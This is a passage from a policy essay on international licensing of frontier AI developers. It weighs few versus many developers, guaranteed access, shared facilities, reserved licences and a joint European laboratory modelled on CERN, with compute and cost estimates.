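which is 4.9% for five developers and 18.2% for 20. Inspectors would also have fewer sites to watch if there were only five, and a slowdown would need fewer signatures. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager's suggestion of an international monopoly takes this reasoning to its limit.

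The calculation treats every developer as equally dangerous. A newcomer training models that the leaders surpassed two years ago probably adds much less risk than a leader trying something new. Five companies in a close race might also take more chances than ten that had agreed on a ceiling. Kapoor and Narayanan's objection about shared flaws still applies.

The concentration of power is itself a danger for governments outside the group. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that these countries must choose between dependency and weakness. If they adopt American or Chinese systems, the supplier's government can copy their data, withhold the best versions or cut off the service. If they hold back, they may fall behind economically and militarily. A licence that permanently reserved the top tier for present members would leave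 them with only these two options.

A country in that position has little reason to help enforce the rules. It could more easily tolerate chip smugglers, or offer land and electricity to developers who wanted to escape their own regulators, as in Belfield's compute havens, than train a frontier model in secret. It would probably not begin with secret training, because that takes so much computing power. In October 2025, the large clusters that Epoch AI knew of in the six G7 countries other than the United States had the computing power of only 79,000 H100s, against 1.08 million in the United States. At half their peak speed, all 79,000 would need about ten months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Training a dangerous model at home would become realistic later, as better methods reduced the computing power required.

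If an AI treaty, like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, set a fixed date for membership and gave special status to every country that had a model trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP by then, governments near that threshold would hurry to cross it in time. Admitting any developer that met published safety conditions would remove this incentive and give excluded countries a reason to cooperate.

The case for having few developers is strong for the most dangerous tier and much weaker for the tiers below it. That case doesn't justify denying other countries access or a vote.

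### Guaranteed access and shared facilities

The easiest remedy is a promise of access. A treaty could forbid a supplier's government to cut off a member state's users without published reasons and, say, 90 days' notice. The treaty would need an exception for emergencies, and the Commerce Department would surely have called Amazon's jailbreak an emergency. The promise's reliability would also depend on relations between the customer and the government that controls the servers.

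Having several suppliers is better protection, as the Dutch experience suggests. Members could agree that if one government cut off a country, developers elsewhere would serve that country's customers. A neutral body could also keep copies of older models and run them for any member in good standing, much as the IAEA's bank in Kazakhstan stores reactor fuel. A hospital's record system might work well enough with a model from the previous year. The neutral body would need excellent security to keep the models from being stolen.

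Abecassis and colleagues doubt that states without a frontier developer could rely on open-weight models for long. They estimate that these models trail closed ones by about three months in some abilities and more than six months overall, and they expect security agencies to block open releases as the models become more dangerous. Some licences for open-weight models also prohibit military use.

Shared facilities would support these states' claim to develop frontier AI. Researchers from many countries could train models in one well-guarded data centre, so inspectors would have only one extra site to visit. European countries already share public supercomputers, and Europe's planned AI gigafactories would each have at least 100,000 advanced chips. *A Narrow Path*, however, proposes limiting a single site to about 10,000 H100s. Under that limit, Europe would have to abandon the gigafactories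 or shrink them to about a tenth of their planned size.

Poorer countries need help with supervision too. *AI Diplomacy for a Multipolar World* (Heijmans, Högklint and Gomes, 2026) proposes that European governments offer partners such as Indonesia and South Africa training, help with auditing AI systems, and investment in data centres. This could help a small country earn a certificate. It would also let the country's regulator decide for itself whether to approve a foreign model, as *Keep the Future Human* would require for the more powerful ones. But the proposal is partly a plan for selling European technology, so the partners might become dependent on Europe instead.

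### Reserved licences

If a scheme limited the number of top-tier licences, it could set some aside for countries that had none. Canada did something similar in 2008, when it reserved part of a radio-spectrum auction for new mobile companies. Several entered the market, but by 2015 the established firms Telus and Rogers had bought two of them, Public Mobile and Mobilicity.

A country without chips or engineers might lend its reserved AI licence to an American developer that had run out of its own, much as some countries register foreign ships. The scheme could prevent this by requiring local control and forbidding a sale for ten years, though some licences would then go unused. It could not relax the safety conditions for the holder, because a model trained in a country new to frontier development can be just as dangerous as any other.

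A reserved place therefore makes most sense for a group of countries that can afford to use it.

### A joint laboratory

Abecassis and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, have written a blueprint for such a group. It is meant for "bridge powers", countries with considerable talent, data and computing power but too little to stay at the frontier alone. They would pool these resources in a few central sites, as European countries did for the physics laboratory CERN. Governments would oversee the partnership but leave daily decisions to its managers, and members would get cheap, guaranteed access to the models.

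The main argument for the partnership is that training a model costs the same for one country as for 20, although serving it costs more as the number of users grows. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the largest cluster will cost $10.8 billion and $20.6 billion in those years. The partnership would bet on new methods and on reliability, which banks and hospitals might pay extra for, rather than try to match American spending.

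The blueprint counts 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as having ties outside the United States and China, but that count includes people born elsewhere who now work for American laboratories and would have to be persuaded to leave. The plan also assumes that American companies will keep selling chips to the partnership. The US government could stop those sales if it feared a new competitor, so the members would still depend on it. That dependence would be less immediate than relying on a service that could be cut off overnight, because members could keep using the hardware they already owned.

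Europe began a version of this on 2 December 2026. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced that Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, together with the European Commission, would combine public computing capacity with private investment in a new laboratory. The laboratory will start with more than €1 billion and should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. That is less than half the projected cost of one leading training run in 2027, although the public computing capacity may cover part of the difference.

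A joint laboratory would suit a licensing scheme because it would satisfy several countries while adding only one developer. In the earlier calculation, seven new national developers would raise the yearly chance of a disaster from 4.9% to 11.4%, and one shared laboratory would raise it to 5.9%. The laboratory could still make a race worse, since Abecassis and colleagues want it to reach the frontier and perhaps pass it. A ceiling like Plan A's, which lets followers catch up, would make it easier for the laboratory to reach the frontier without worsening a race.

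The founders would also have to agree on who licenses the laboratory. With sites in seven countries, it could apply to the most lenient regulator, and each government would be judging a project it had paid for. A single European authority, working like the European Central Bank (ECB), would avoid the first problem and reduce the second. Six of the seven founders already accept the ECB's decisions on banking licences, and Poland, which does not use the euro, accepts the same EU court as the other six. If Canada or Japan joined, the members would have to create a common authority from scratch.
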